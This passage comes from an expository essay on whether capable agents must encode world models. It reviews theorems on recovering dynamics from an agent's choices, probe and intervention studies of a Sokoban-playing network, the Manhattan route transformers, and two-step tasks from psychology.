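For the sticking door, with 250 tries and δ at 0.1, the bound is 0.043, compared with 0.031 for a deterministic agent. It grows without limit as δ approaches 1/2.

This makes sense because an agent could flip a coin at every bet. It would win half the time, which is at least half as often as any other agent could, so its failure rate would never exceed 1/2. Yet no one could learn anything about the door from its choices. A deterministic agent can't do this, which is why the original theorem holds for any δ below 1. So for agents that act at random, the claim that even a poor agent must encode the dynamics is false for goals of this kind, because an agent that does no better than a coin flip need not encode them.

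### Hidden states

Cifuentes also proves that the same bound holds when the agent can't see the true state. This result seems too strong, since it covers environments in which every state looks the same, and it is hard to see how an agent that never finds out where it is could encode the probability that a particular door opens.

Suppose the three rooms are completely dark. The agent makes its bet with its first action and then moves at random. Each time it happens to go left in the Hall, the door opens with probability 0.3, whether or not the agent can tell, and eventually it will have made all 10 tries. So once the agent has made its bet, moving at random is as good as any other behaviour. The bet still depends on the 0.3, so an agent that always bets well must encode that number, but it needn't encode anything else about the rooms.

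Cifuentes acknowledges that this is odd. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. In practice, it could learn which bets to make only if something other than its own observations revealed whether it had succeeded. Cifuentes suggests that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false, because random movement would no longer be optimal. The result does fail if the goals refer to observations instead of states. When all rooms look identical, an agent can be optimal for every goal about what it observes without encoding any transition probability.

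Nayebi starts from observations instead. A *test* consists of a sequence of actions and a set of results that count as passing, such as "go left twice and see the Lab at the end". The agent bets on whether the test will be passed, the actions are then carried out, and the agent wins if it was right. The target is now the agent's *predictive state* rather than the transition function. The predictive state is the list of probabilities of passing each test, given everything the agent has observed so far.

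Simple bets of this kind aren't enough to recover the predictive state. Suppose a sealed box shows 0 forever once opened, with probability r, and otherwise shows 1 forever. If r is above 1/2, the best bet is always on 0, whether r is 0.6 or 0.9. An observer can recover r by offering a choice between the test and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and then varying that chance. If the agent prefers the box to a lottery with a chance of 0.65 but not to one with a chance of 0.75, r is somewhere in between. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average failure rate δ̄, Nayebi proves that

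$$\mathbb E\,(\hat p-p)^2\le2\bar\delta+\frac{1}{4K^2}$$

where p is the true probability of passing the test. With 10 lotteries and an average failure rate of 1%, the typical (root-mean-square) error is at most 0.15. Reducing it to 0.05 would require an average failure rate of at most about 0.1%, even with many more lotteries.

A related theorem concerns the agent's memory. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but a test has a 90% chance of success after one and a 10% chance after the other. An agent with the same memory in both cases must bet the same way in both, so its failure rate on that test, averaged over the two histories, is at least 0.44. To do better, an agent must remember something that distinguishes the histories.

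These results fit real agents better than Cifuentes's dark rooms do, because they concern what an agent expects to observe. But the objection about unnatural goals is stronger here, because the agent only predicts while someone or something else acts, so the assumed competence is itself an ability to predict.

### An environment that changes without notice

So far, the agent's environment has stayed the same. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that face one of several environments in each episode without being told which. Such an agent has to work out which environment it is in from experience, so any information it has about the current environment must be in its memory.

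Their first theorem applies when two environments require different actions in the same state for the same goal. An agent with the same memory in both would make the same choices, and so would do badly in at least one. How much the memories must differ depends on how much value the wrong action loses. Suppose the agent always reaches this state, discounting reduces rewards there by 10%, and the wrong action lowers value by 0.1. If the agent's total shortfall is at most 0.01 in each environment, the distributions of its memory states in the two environments can overlap by at most about 22%.

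This shows that the memory distinguishes the environments, but not that it encodes their dynamics. To show that it does, Yamin and colleagues also assume that the memory is sufficient to estimate the values of certain probe goals, which depend only on the next step. Their second theorem then guarantees that one can decode approximate next-state probabilities from the memory. But the assumption is close to the conclusion, because the value of a goal for the next step is already a next-state probability or an average over such probabilities, as with a discount factor of 0.

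The researchers tested the idea in ForkWorld, a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork. The agent must reach either the upper or the lower end, and in half the episodes the "up" and "down" actions are swapped. The researchers trained several kinds of Q-learning agent, with eight runs of each. They then tested whether a simple classifier could detect from the agent's internal state at the fork whether the actions were swapped. They also tested whether a second network could use that state and the next action to predict where the agent would go. The baseline for this prediction is always the most common next position.

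| Agent | Success rate | Version read correctly on later visits to the fork | Prediction error at the fork | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 50% | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Short window of recent steps | 88% | 97% | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent, sees states | 75% | 97% | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Recurrent, sees states and actions | 78% | 100% | 0.28 | 0.48 |

An agent without memory succeeded every time when it was given a label for the version. Without the label, it did worse than the 50% it could have got by guessing, because it often hesitated at the fork or went back into the corridor until time ran out. A recurrent agent with the label reached only 78%, so the recurrent agents' failures are probably due more to difficulties in training than to missing information.

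On the first visit to the fork, the classifier did no better than chance for any agent without the label, because nothing in the corridor reveals which version the agent is in. The theorem compares the agent with the best policy for each version, which turns the right way the first time. No agent without the label can come close enough to that standard in both versions of ForkWorld to test the theorem's exact bound. The experiment still supports the general idea that an agent must remember what it discovers about its environment.

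### A change that someone announces

An agent may also have to cope with changes it is told about. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a result about this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, a year before the theorem on goals. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have already had a certain treatment. The doctor is told about the treatment but must make good decisions without a chance to experiment.

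Adapting to a new environment can require knowledge that reaching new goals in the old one does not. Suppose that in one ward an infection and a fever always appear and disappear together. A doctor who knows how likely each outcome is after each action can plan for any goal involving the two. Now the doctor moves to a ward where all patients have taken a drug that suppresses fever. These patients may still be infected and need treatment if the infection causes the fever, but not if the fever causes the infection. The probabilities from the old ward are the same in both cases, so the doctor can't use them to tell which causes the other. Richens and colleagues use an abstract version of this example to argue that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

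The proof resembles the bets on the door. Suppose one treatment is worth 1 if the patient is infected and 0 otherwise, while another is always worth 0.2. The agent is told that a fraction q of patients, chosen at random, have been cured. If the original infection rate is d, the first treatment is now worth d(1 − q) on average. If the agent switches to the second treatment when q passes 0.5, an observer can infer that d is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. By making many such changes and noting where the agent switches, the observer can recover the probabilities and causal links among all the variables that affect the outcome. Richens and Everitt prove that this works exactly for optimal agents, except in finely tuned cases. If an agent falls slightly short of optimal, the error grows in proportion to the shortfall, and the observer may miss weak causal links.

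*Math for AI safety* (2026) contrasts agents like these with a thermostat, which works toward its set temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay fixed. The theorem assumes that an agent makes good decisions after changes to any of the relevant variables, and few agents are that adaptable. It also covers only decisions that don't affect the outcome by changing the environment, such as classifying an image. That excludes the three rooms and most of reinforcement learning. According to Yamin and colleagues, Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan extended the result to sequential decisions in 2025.

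The assumption that the agent is told about each change is less of a problem. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent that copes without being told could ignore the announcement, so it must have the same knowledge as one that is told. But ForkWorld shows that an agent could rarely cope immediately without being told, because it usually has to find out what has changed first.

An agent can have a perfect world model and still be unable to answer some causal questions, such as what would have happened if it had acted differently. Nayebi gives an example with two actions and a hidden coin. In one world, the coin alone decides whether the next state is 0 or 1. In the other, the second action reverses the coin's effect. Either action leads to each state half the time in both worlds, so their transition functions are identical. But if the first action has just led to state 1, the second action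 would also have led to state 1 in the first world, and to state 0 in the other world.

### What a real agent could satisfy

It is very unlikely that any trained agent satisfies the original premise, a fixed failure rate on every composite goal up to a large depth. Even the small model-based agents that Richens and colleagues trained failed completely on some goals. Many agents can't receive such goals at all. A robot arm trained to reach positions takes a position as its input, so it can't be given a goal like "at most 2 successes in 10 tries". Richens and colleagues note that some agents can follow instructions in Linear Temporal Logic. Those would be the natural agents to try the procedure on.

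The most realistic version combines Nayebi's weaker requirements. The agent may choose at random and see only part of its environment, and it needs a low average failure rate on a specified set of tests. Researchers could measure that failure rate instead of assuming it. The tests could be ordinary tasks with deadlines, like the choice between the sticking door and the courier, as long as the odds of the alternative are known.

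This version supports the more modest conclusion that the agent must encode the predictions its tests depend on, to an accuracy set by its failure rate. Nayebi observes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish things its goals never test. An agent tested only on deliveries to the Lab might encode the 0.3 quite accurately and nothing about the Store, and so have only part of a world model. It would need the whole transition function only if its goals depended on all of it, and more varied goals depend on more of it.

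These experiments offer little evidence about how much model-free agents encode in practice. Only the ForkWorld agents learned by a model-free method, and those with a memory stored usable information in it about where an action would lead. But Yamin and colleagues obtained this information by training a decoder on the agents' internal states rather than inferring it from their choices, and the environment had only two versions to tell apart.

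## Storing a model and using it: evidence from inside trained networks

An agent can store information about where its actions lead, as the ForkWorld agents did, without using it. The claim that an agent "has" a world model can therefore mean several things:

- The dynamics are *recoverable* if an observer can calculate them from the agent's policy or values.
- They are *decodable* if an observer can read them from the agent's activations, the numbers that its network computes as it runs.
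- They are *causal* if changing the decoded content changes the agent's behaviour to match.
- The agent *searches* if it generates several possible futures, predicts how good each one would be and picks among them.

An agent can meet one of these conditions and fail the next. Suppose a designer takes the 180 bets from which an observer could estimate every transition probability in the three rooms, writes the best first action for each into a table, and has the agent look up its goal there. An observer can recover the dynamics from the whole table. For example, the entries for bets on the door change from "right" to "left" at three successes in ten tries, which shows that the transition probability there is about 0.3. But when the agent acts, it has only its goal and a single entry, and the 0.3 can't be decoded from the word "left".

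Now suppose a network keeps a count of how often the door opens but is trained only to reach the Lab. The door's 0.3 probability of opening can be decoded from the count. But "left" is the best action in the Hall whatever the probability, so the agent doesn't need the count, and changing the count to give 0.6 instead would not change its choice.

The stored probability would causally affect the choice of an agent that has to get a parcel to the Lab and has time either to try the door once or to use a courier who arrives on time half the time. If the agent uses the door when the stored probability is above 0.5, changing it from 0.3 to 0.6 makes the agent switch from the courier to the door. The agent still makes only one comparison and doesn't search.

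An agent that searches can also fail the other conditions, because its model may be wrong. For example, a planner could use the value-equivalent model that swaps the Lab and the Store. An observer may also decode the current state or the agent's plan instead of the dynamics, neither of which is a world model.

### Does the inside matter?

The lookup table illustrates a general objection to arguments from behaviour. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth (2022) asks for a proof that any system which robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of outcomes very probably contains a world model and a search process. Both must be components of the system's internal structure, each mostly separate from the rest. The world model takes in observations, and the search process takes in a goal, queries the world model and returns a plan. Wentworth warns that "behavior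 equivalence gets no credit", so it is not enough to prove that a system behaves as if it had these components. Wentworth gives the good regulator theorem as an example of a result that falls short in this way. The theorem of Richens and colleagues would also fall short, since it holds for any agent with the right policy, including a lookup table.

A commenter on Wentworth's post describes an agent that behaves as if it had a model, although nobody could find one inside it. It draws many candidate models at random and adjusts its plan a little for each, by an amount that depends on how well that candidate fits the data. In the parcel example, candidates that put the door's probability above 0.5 would move the plan towards the door, and the rest would move it towards the courier. The candidates near 0.3 would change the plan most, so the agent would settle on the courier without storing an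 estimate of the probability. The commenter adds that this would generally take more computation than using an explicit model.

Richens and colleagues would reply that an agent's information limits what it can do, however that information is arranged. Whoever filled in a table of 180 correct bets needed the transition probabilities, at least approximately.

This is a good account of what an agent can achieve in a fixed environment, but how the agent stores what it knows matters when something changes. If the door's probability rises to 0.6, an agent that stores the probability has to correct one number, while an agent that stores the table has to correct six entries separately, three for bets on reaching the Lab and three for bets on staying in the Hall.

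A table also becomes too large to store as the number of goals grows, so a network of limited size has to exploit what the goals have in common. Wentworth expects a proof to use compression arguments like this one. Until someone finds a proof, researchers can learn how a trained network arranges its information only by examining the network itself.

### Probes and interventions

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that takes a network's activations and predicts a label, such as the direction in which a box will move. It gives each label k the score

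$$l_k=w_k\cdot g$$

where g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of weights that the probe has learned. The label with the highest score is the prediction.

A probe might succeed by working out the answer itself instead of finding it in the network. Richens and colleagues point out that it can then be unclear whether the model is in the agent, the probe or the combination of the two. To reduce this risk, researchers keep probes small and compare them with probes that receive the raw observation.

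An accurate probe shows that information can be decoded from a network's activations. To test whether that information affects behavior, an experimenter can add w_k to the activations, which raises the score for label k, and watch what the agent does. Richens and colleagues warn that this reasoning can be circular, because assuming that an agent will respond sensibly to such edits is close to assuming that it has a causal model. The concern is fair, but an experimenter can measure the response instead of assuming it. A failed edit is still hard to interpret, since the edited activations may conflict with others that the experimenter left alone.

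### Thinking time in Sokoban

Most of the evidence about model-free agents comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The agent can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The game is deterministic, and the agent sees the whole grid.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM on 900,000 levels. This is the recurrent network that performs better with more time to compute. Its main version makes three passes, called ticks, through its three layers before each action. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels. Under the same conditions, I2A, a network with a built-in structure for simulating futures, solved 84%, and a Value Iteration Network solved 56%.

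Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. A planner should benefit from extra time, so they made the trained agent stand still for up to 10 steps at the start of each level. Its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve. The agent had trained with four boxes, and its performance fell by only 3.5% with up to seven.

These results show that the network does something useful over several steps of computation, but they don't show what. It could be planning, or applying learned rules of thumb that take several steps to run.

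### Decoding a plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on a network of the same design. For each square of the grid, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". Each probe received only the 32 activations for that square in one layer, so it had 160 weights. These probes did far better than probes that received the raw observation.

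Together, the predictions for all squares form a plan of connected routes from boxes to targets. The plan grows forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes a short route appears first, turns out to be blocked and is replaced by a longer one. When the agent had to wait five steps before moving, the decoded plan predicted its later behaviour more and more accurately.

The researchers then tried to make the agent follow a plan it would normally reject. They used levels with a short and a long route for either the agent or a box. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations along the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table shows success rates in percent, with random weights of similar size as a control.

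| Edited layer | Agent's route | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 34 | 56 | 32 |
| 2 | 90 | 30 | 73 | 31 |
| 3 | 99 | 28 | 81 | 4 |

Random edits often worked too, probably because almost any disturbance can divert the agent from the short route. But edits using the probe's weights worked much more often, so the decoded plan influences what the agent does. In snapshots from the first 50 million steps of training, the agent reliably gained from extra thinking time only once the probes could decode its plan well.

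Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues repeated the test on much harder levels in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They noticed that the agent sometimes walks in circles before it pushes a box. The decoded plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times, which suggests that the agent had learned to use them to gain time for planning.

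In these levels, a probe could decode the agent's own planned path, but this representation had little causal effect on the agent's moves. The probe had an F1 score of 72 out of 100, a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed cases, but edits based on the probe changed the agent's next move as intended only 7% of the time.

### Part of a transition model

A plan specifies what the agent will do, but not what would happen if it did something else. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the same network's weights to find out where the plan comes from. The network's memory consists of 96 *channels*, each a grid with one number per square. The researchers inspected every channel and identified 59 as *path channels*. In the simplest kind, a high number on a square means that a box there, or the agent, will move in a particular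 direction. When they erased what the path channels carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

Editing path channels directly was also more effective than using probes. The table shows how often an edit changed a move as intended, in percent. "Best case" means an edit counted as a success if it worked for any of the three alternative directions.

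| Edit | Box moves | Agent moves |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, average | 49.3 | 7.1 |
| Probe, best case | 82.5 | 20.7 |
| Path channels, best case | 86.3 | 53.2 |

Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes put weight on activations that merely accompany the plan. They also found that the agent's own path matters only when it isn't pushing a box. This probably explains why edits to that path worked so well for Bush and colleagues, whose agent was walking towards the boxes at the time.

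The weights between path channels extend the plan. In a channel for "right", they copy activation from each square to the one on its right, where a pushed box would end up. Other weights extend a path backwards from its target, or pass it from one direction's channel to another's so that it can turn. Walls and other obstacles add negative activation, which stops the path. The same weights can carry these negative values back along a path that leads to a dead end, erasing it. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. When the researchers removed the weights responsible for this, both paths stayed active.

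So the network's weights contain part of a transition model (a push moves a box one square unless something is in the way), and the network uses it to choose its actions. This is better evidence than any decoded plan for the claim that model-free training can produce a model that the agent uses. After the researchers made the path-extending weights 1.4 times as large, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 levels.

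It is less clear how far the result generalises. Sokoban has no probabilities to learn, and its rules are the same everywhere on the board. The network's designers gave it a memory laid out like the board and made it apply the same weights at every square, which makes a rule of this kind easy to learn. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same mechanisms in four more networks, but all had this design, and they left 21 channels of the main network unexplained. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a more ordinary image-processing network and in an agent playing a simplified version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

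Whether the network searches is also debatable. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't do this. They couldn't find a value for each plan with any probe, and extra time didn't help the network most on the levels where A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine the most positions.

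The 2025 findings strengthen the case for search, since the network develops competing paths and discards bad ones. But it seems to select short paths mainly because they connect a box to a target first, not because it compares their predicted rewards. Wentworth's definition requires a search component, separate from the world model, that takes in a goal and returns a plan. The network as a whole turns targets into plans, but the same weights predict where a box would go and extend the plan, so the model and the search are not separate parts.

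### Othello and chess

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next move in transcripts of Othello games. The networks were given only the moves, but the researchers could decode the position of the pieces from the networks' activations with a probe. When they edited the activations to represent a different position, the predicted moves changed to match. Richens and colleagues class this as a state representation, not a world model.

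Erik Jenner and colleagues reported in 2024 that a chess-playing network looks ahead. This result is closer to the Sokoban findings because it concerns future moves. Bush and colleagues note that the chess study did not investigate a wider ability to plan.

### Good directions from an incoherent map

Striking counter-evidence comes from transformers that gave directions in Manhattan. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) represented the streets as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links. They trained the transformers only to predict the next item in a route, which consisted of a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "east".

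One model trained on the shortest routes between real taxi pick-up and drop-off points. Another trained on routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic. A third trained on random walks through the city. All three gave legal routes between new pairs of places at least 96% of the time, and 97% of the first model's answers were the shortest possible.

They also passed the usual tests for a world model. Almost every predicted turn was legal, and a probe could usually decode the current intersection. But Vafa and colleagues show that legal moves are weak evidence. In one of their examples, players drop discs into a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

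They therefore designed a stricter test. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the same turns should be possible from there on, so the model passes if it allows the same continuations after both. They also tested the models with detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with the legal turn it ranked least likely, always keeping the destination reachable. All figures in the table are percentages.

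| Training routes | Intersection decoded | Same continuations | Legal routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91 | 10 | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 |
| Shortest with traffic | 92 | 5 | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 50 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 51 |

The shortest routes used in training had just under 40 turns on average. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of such routes would contain at least one. About a third of the model's routes failed, so a single detour probably made the model fail in most cases.

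The two models trained on shortest routes also did badly on a test of whether a model distinguishes different places by the turns that are legal from each. That result is less damaging, because a navigator with a perfect map would also fail this test if it only ever considered shortest routes. It would reject legal turns that lead out of the way. But it would pass the test of same continuations and cope with detours.

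Even the model trained on random walks did not have a coherent map. Vafa and colleagues took routes it generated between 6,400 pairs of places and drew the streets those routes required. Some streets labelled north-west ran east, and others would have had to pass over the buildings and roads between distant points. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

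The same tests separated two of the Othello networks that had done well on the earlier tests, one trained on championship games and the other on artificially generated games. The championship network usually failed to treat identical positions alike, and it broke down as soon as the researchers forced an unusual move. The network trained on artificial games passed both tests almost perfectly. So a network may not use a state consistently even when researchers can decode that state from it.

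### Whether this contradicts the theorem

Manhattan's intersections form about 21 million pairs of start and destination, so these models could be given a great many goals. They performed well on these goals but lacked an accurate map. This looks like a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently general agent must encode the dynamics.

However, the taxi models don't meet the theorem's premises. Richens and colleagues assume competence at composite goals, which could include passing a given intersection, turning east there and arriving at another intersection. The taxi models could only receive a start and a destination. Such goals leave part of the map undetermined even for a perfect navigator, because a street that is never on the shortest route between any two places doesn't affect any choice of route.

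The models' competence was also narrower than their success rates suggest. After a detour, the rest of the journey is an ordinary trip, which the model could probably have planned if given its new position as the start. It failed because it had to work out that position from an unusual sequence of turns and then act as it would after any other route to the same place. The probe could usually decode the current intersection on ordinary routes, but the model's next turn depended on how it had got there.

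Even an agent that met the theorem's premises might get lost after a detour. The theorem's failure rate applies to an agent that follows its own policy. In a city where the result of every turn is fixed, such an agent reaches places only by turns it chose. Overriding its choices can therefore put it in a situation that the premises don't cover.

The taxi models are consistent with the theorem, but they count against a looser claim that people might draw from it, that success at many varied tasks is good evidence of an accurate model. The proof requires an agent that succeeds at goals chosen to depend on each transition. Vafa and colleagues prove a similar result in their own setting. They show that a model must have recovered the map if it never confuses legal and illegal turns after any legal sequence. But a model can be right about nearly all turns on ordinary routes and still be far from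 recovering the map.

### Many goals or many levels

The model trained on random walks handled detours best, although it was given only a start and a destination, like the other models, and not a richer kind of goal. Its routes were more varied and included many that a driver would have no reason to take. It also trained on 91 million routes, compared with 2.9 million for the shortest-route model, and was much larger. Size alone probably does not explain the result, because the model trained on routes with traffic was just as large and did no better than the shortest-route model. The variety of experience may therefore matter more than the number of goals.

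In Zhu's formulation, the transition probabilities depend on the environment e and the reward depends on the task g. Training on many goals, as in the theorem, varies g while the dynamics stay fixed. The Sokoban agents instead always had the same task, to put every box on a target, and trained on 900,000 levels with different walls, boxes and targets. The target positions, which could be described as a goal that the agent reads from the screen, changed only along with the rest of the level.

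Guez and colleagues varied the number of training levels. With 10,000 levels, their main network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels, and a smaller network's was 33.5 points lower. With only 1,000 levels, the networks did worse even on the training levels. These results suggest that varied levels help an agent learn a general method, but they don't show whether varied goals do the same, and the researchers did not look inside the networks.

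### The missing experiment

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the number of a reinforcement learning agent's training goals and then measured how much information its activations contain about the dynamics. Letcher and colleagues varied the number of goals in their four-room mazes, but they extracted the models from Q-values rather than activations. Each added goal gives that method more equations, so it could recover a better model even if the activations contained no more information about the dynamics.

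Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, did look at activations, but in transformers that don't act in an environment. The transformers learned to answer geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them, without seeing a map. Networks trained on one type of question arranged the cities very differently from each other in their activations. Networks trained on two or three types arranged them more alike, even when they shared no question type. On a scale where 1 means the same geometry, their average similarity levelled off at about 0.85 in the later layers. Networks trained on one type were also accurate, so better performance alone doesn't explain the convergence.

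Training on more tasks did not help in every respect, however. When Park added 100 invented cities to a network that had trained on all seven types of question, teaching it the distances to these cities did not enable it to answer other questions about them, but teaching it the angles did. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025), a theoretical study, also finds that the choice of tasks matters. If the training tasks are a uniform sample of all possible ones, the network's representation may be an arbitrary scrambling of the true variables, but weighting the sample even slightly toward simple tasks can rule out all but simple transformations of them. Both studies concern how a network represents the state of a world, not how actions change that state.

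To isolate the effect of goals on a learned model of the dynamics, an experiment would have to hold the agents' experience fixed. Every agent could have the same network and train for the same number of updates on the same recorded steps from one maze. Moves would fail with a probability set at random for each cell, so that a probe couldn't predict their results from the layout. Some agents would train on one goal and others on 4, 16 or 64, with no hindsight relabelling to any other goals. A control group would train on 64 multiples of a single reward function, which together carry no more information than one.

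After training, the researchers would give all the agents a goal they had in common, record their activations, and train a small probe on these to predict the failure probabilities in half of the cells. They would then test the probe on the other half. In the experiments of Letcher and colleagues, better agents also yielded more accurate models, so a fair comparison would need agents that are equally good at the common goal. The researchers could then edit a decoded probability and check whether the agent changes its choice when the better option depends on that probability, as with the parcel and the courier.

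A second set of agents would train on one goal in 4, 16 or 64 mazes, with the same total amount of data. If the probe's error fell with more independent goals, but not with rescaled copies of one goal or with more mazes, the drop would be due to the goals themselves.

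## Behavioural tests: changing the reward and changing the environment

An experimenter who can't look inside an agent can still change its environment and see what it does next. The test must measure the agent's choice before the agent can relearn by trial and error, because almost any learner eventually adapts. One kind of change moves the reward and leaves the transition function the same, and the other changes where actions lead.

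Suppose four agents have learned about the three rooms, and we then tell them about one of two changes. In the first test, the reward moves from the Lab to the Store. In the second, the reward stays at the Lab, but "left" and "right" swap their effects in the Hall. Each agent can correct any stored number that directly represents the change, but it gets no new experience. After either change, "right" is the best action in the Hall. The table gives each agent's values for "left" and "right" and the action it takes.

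| Agent | Reward moves to the Store | "Left" and "right" swap |
|---|---|---|
| Cached Q-values for the Lab | 0.522, 0.130: left (wrong) | 0.522, 0.130: left (wrong) |
| Successor representation for always going left | 0, 1: right | 0.522, 0.130: left (wrong) |
| Goal-conditioned value function | 0.567, 1.333: right | 0.522, 0.130: left (wrong) |
| Planner with an updated one-step model | 0.567, 1.333: right | 0.130, 0.522: right |

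After the swap, an agent that keeps going left moves back and forth between the Hall and the Store and never reaches the Lab.

The goal-conditioned agent passes the first test because the goal is one of its inputs, so when the goal changes it reads a different row of its table. The effects of its actions are not an input, but every value it learned depends on them. The swap therefore makes all six of its values for the Hall wrong, and the agent has no procedure for correcting them. It fails the second test even though its values determine the dynamics exactly. It could pass with an extra input identifying the version of the environment, like the label some ForkWorld agents received, but only for versions it had trained on.

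Even the first test is easy only if the new reward matches one of the agent's goals. Suppose the reward is now 1 at the Lab and 0.45 at the Store. If the agent weights its values for the two goals by these rewards and sums them, it gets 0.777 for "left" and 0.730 for "right", so it goes left. But "right" is better, with a true value of 0.6 against 0.555 for "left". The sum is misleading because it assumes the agent can follow the best policy for each goal at once.

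### Devaluation

Psychologists used such tests on animals long before anyone applied them to machines. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the standard one, *outcome devaluation*. An animal learns to press two levers, each for pellets of a different flavour. The experimenter then makes one flavour unappealing, for example by pairing it with illness in a different place, and lets the animal press the levers again without delivering any food. An animal that predicts which pellet each lever brings will avoid the lever for the devalued flavour. One that has stored only how much reward each lever brought will not distinguish between them. The second lever is a control, since illness might make an animal less keen to press anything.

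Animals tend to pass this test early in training but can fail it after much more practice. Researchers have interpreted this as a shift from model-based to model-free control. Devaluation changes only the reward, though, so an animal could also pass by using something like a successor representation.

### The two-step task

A devaluation experiment yields only a few informative choices. Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a task that repeats a similar test on every trial (*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, 2011). A person chooses between two options, A and B. Option A leads to state a 70% of the time and to state b otherwise, and option B does the reverse. In either state, the person chooses again between two options, each of which may pay money. The chances of payment drift slowly, but the 70% and 30% transition probabilities stay fixed.

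Trials with a rare transition are informative because model-free learners and planners respond to them differently. Suppose both states are worth 0.5. Someone chooses A, lands in b and wins, which raises the value of b to 0.6. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because A came before the win. A planner calculates that A is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and B is worth 0.57, so it switches to B. After a common transition, a win makes both learners more likely to repeat their choice.

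Daw and colleagues tested 17 people on about 200 trials each. On average, people were more likely to repeat a rewarded choice, as a model-free learner would, but the effect of a reward also depended on whether the transition was common or rare, as it would for a model-based learner. The best-fitting account combined the two strategies, with a median weight of 39% on the model-based values. Brain scans showed that activity in the ventral striatum, a region associated with reward, also reflected both kinds of prediction, in proportions that matched people's choices. The researchers had expected it to follow only the model-free predictions.

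### Strategies that imitate planning

Akam and colleagues simulated several agents on this task and found that planning made almost no difference to how often an agent was rewarded. A planner was rewarded on 55.7% of trials and a simple model-free agent on 55.8%, compared with 50% for random choices. They then studied a simplified version, in which the common transition happens 80% of the time and one state gives a reward far more often than the other until the two swap reward probabilities. In that version, the planner was rewarded on 64.9% of trials and the model-free agent on 59.4%.

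But the simplified task also rewards a shortcut. An agent can treat the place and result of the last trial as a cue and learn, by ordinary model-free updates, what to do after each cue:

| Last trial | Next choice |
|---|---|
| Win in state a | A |
| No win in state a | B |
| Win in state b | B |
| No win in state b | A |

If this agent chooses A, lands in b by a rare transition and wins, it switches to B as a planner would, although it never predicts where an option leads. An analysis that looks several trials back can distinguish it from a planner, because only the last trial affects its choices. Akam and colleagues also built an agent that keeps a running estimate of which state is currently more rewarding and always makes the same choice when a given state seems better. Its choices looked much like the planner's even in the longer analysis, and it won about as often. Fitting both models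 to simulated choices told the two apart, but researchers can only fit a rival strategy if they have thought of it.

These shortcuts are also possible in the original task, but they are a less plausible explanation of its results, because they earn people little extra money and experimenters usually explain the transitions in advance. They are a bigger concern in animal experiments, where the subjects train for a long time without instructions. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task that addresses this by occasionally reversing the transition probabilities, so that a fixed rule linking the place of a win to the next choice stops working.

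### Changed rewards against changed transitions

The original two-step task never changes where options lead, so it can't distinguish a planner from an agent with a successor representation. In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues compared changes to the reward with changes to the environment. People first watched two sequences of three images, each followed by a reward. They then saw the sequences again from the second image on, with either the two rewards or the two final images swapped. Finally, they said which of the two first images they preferred. Either swap should reverse their initial preference, but they had not seen the first images since the change, so they had to combine old and new information. According to *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, researchers had traditionally taken success after either change as a sign of model-based learning.

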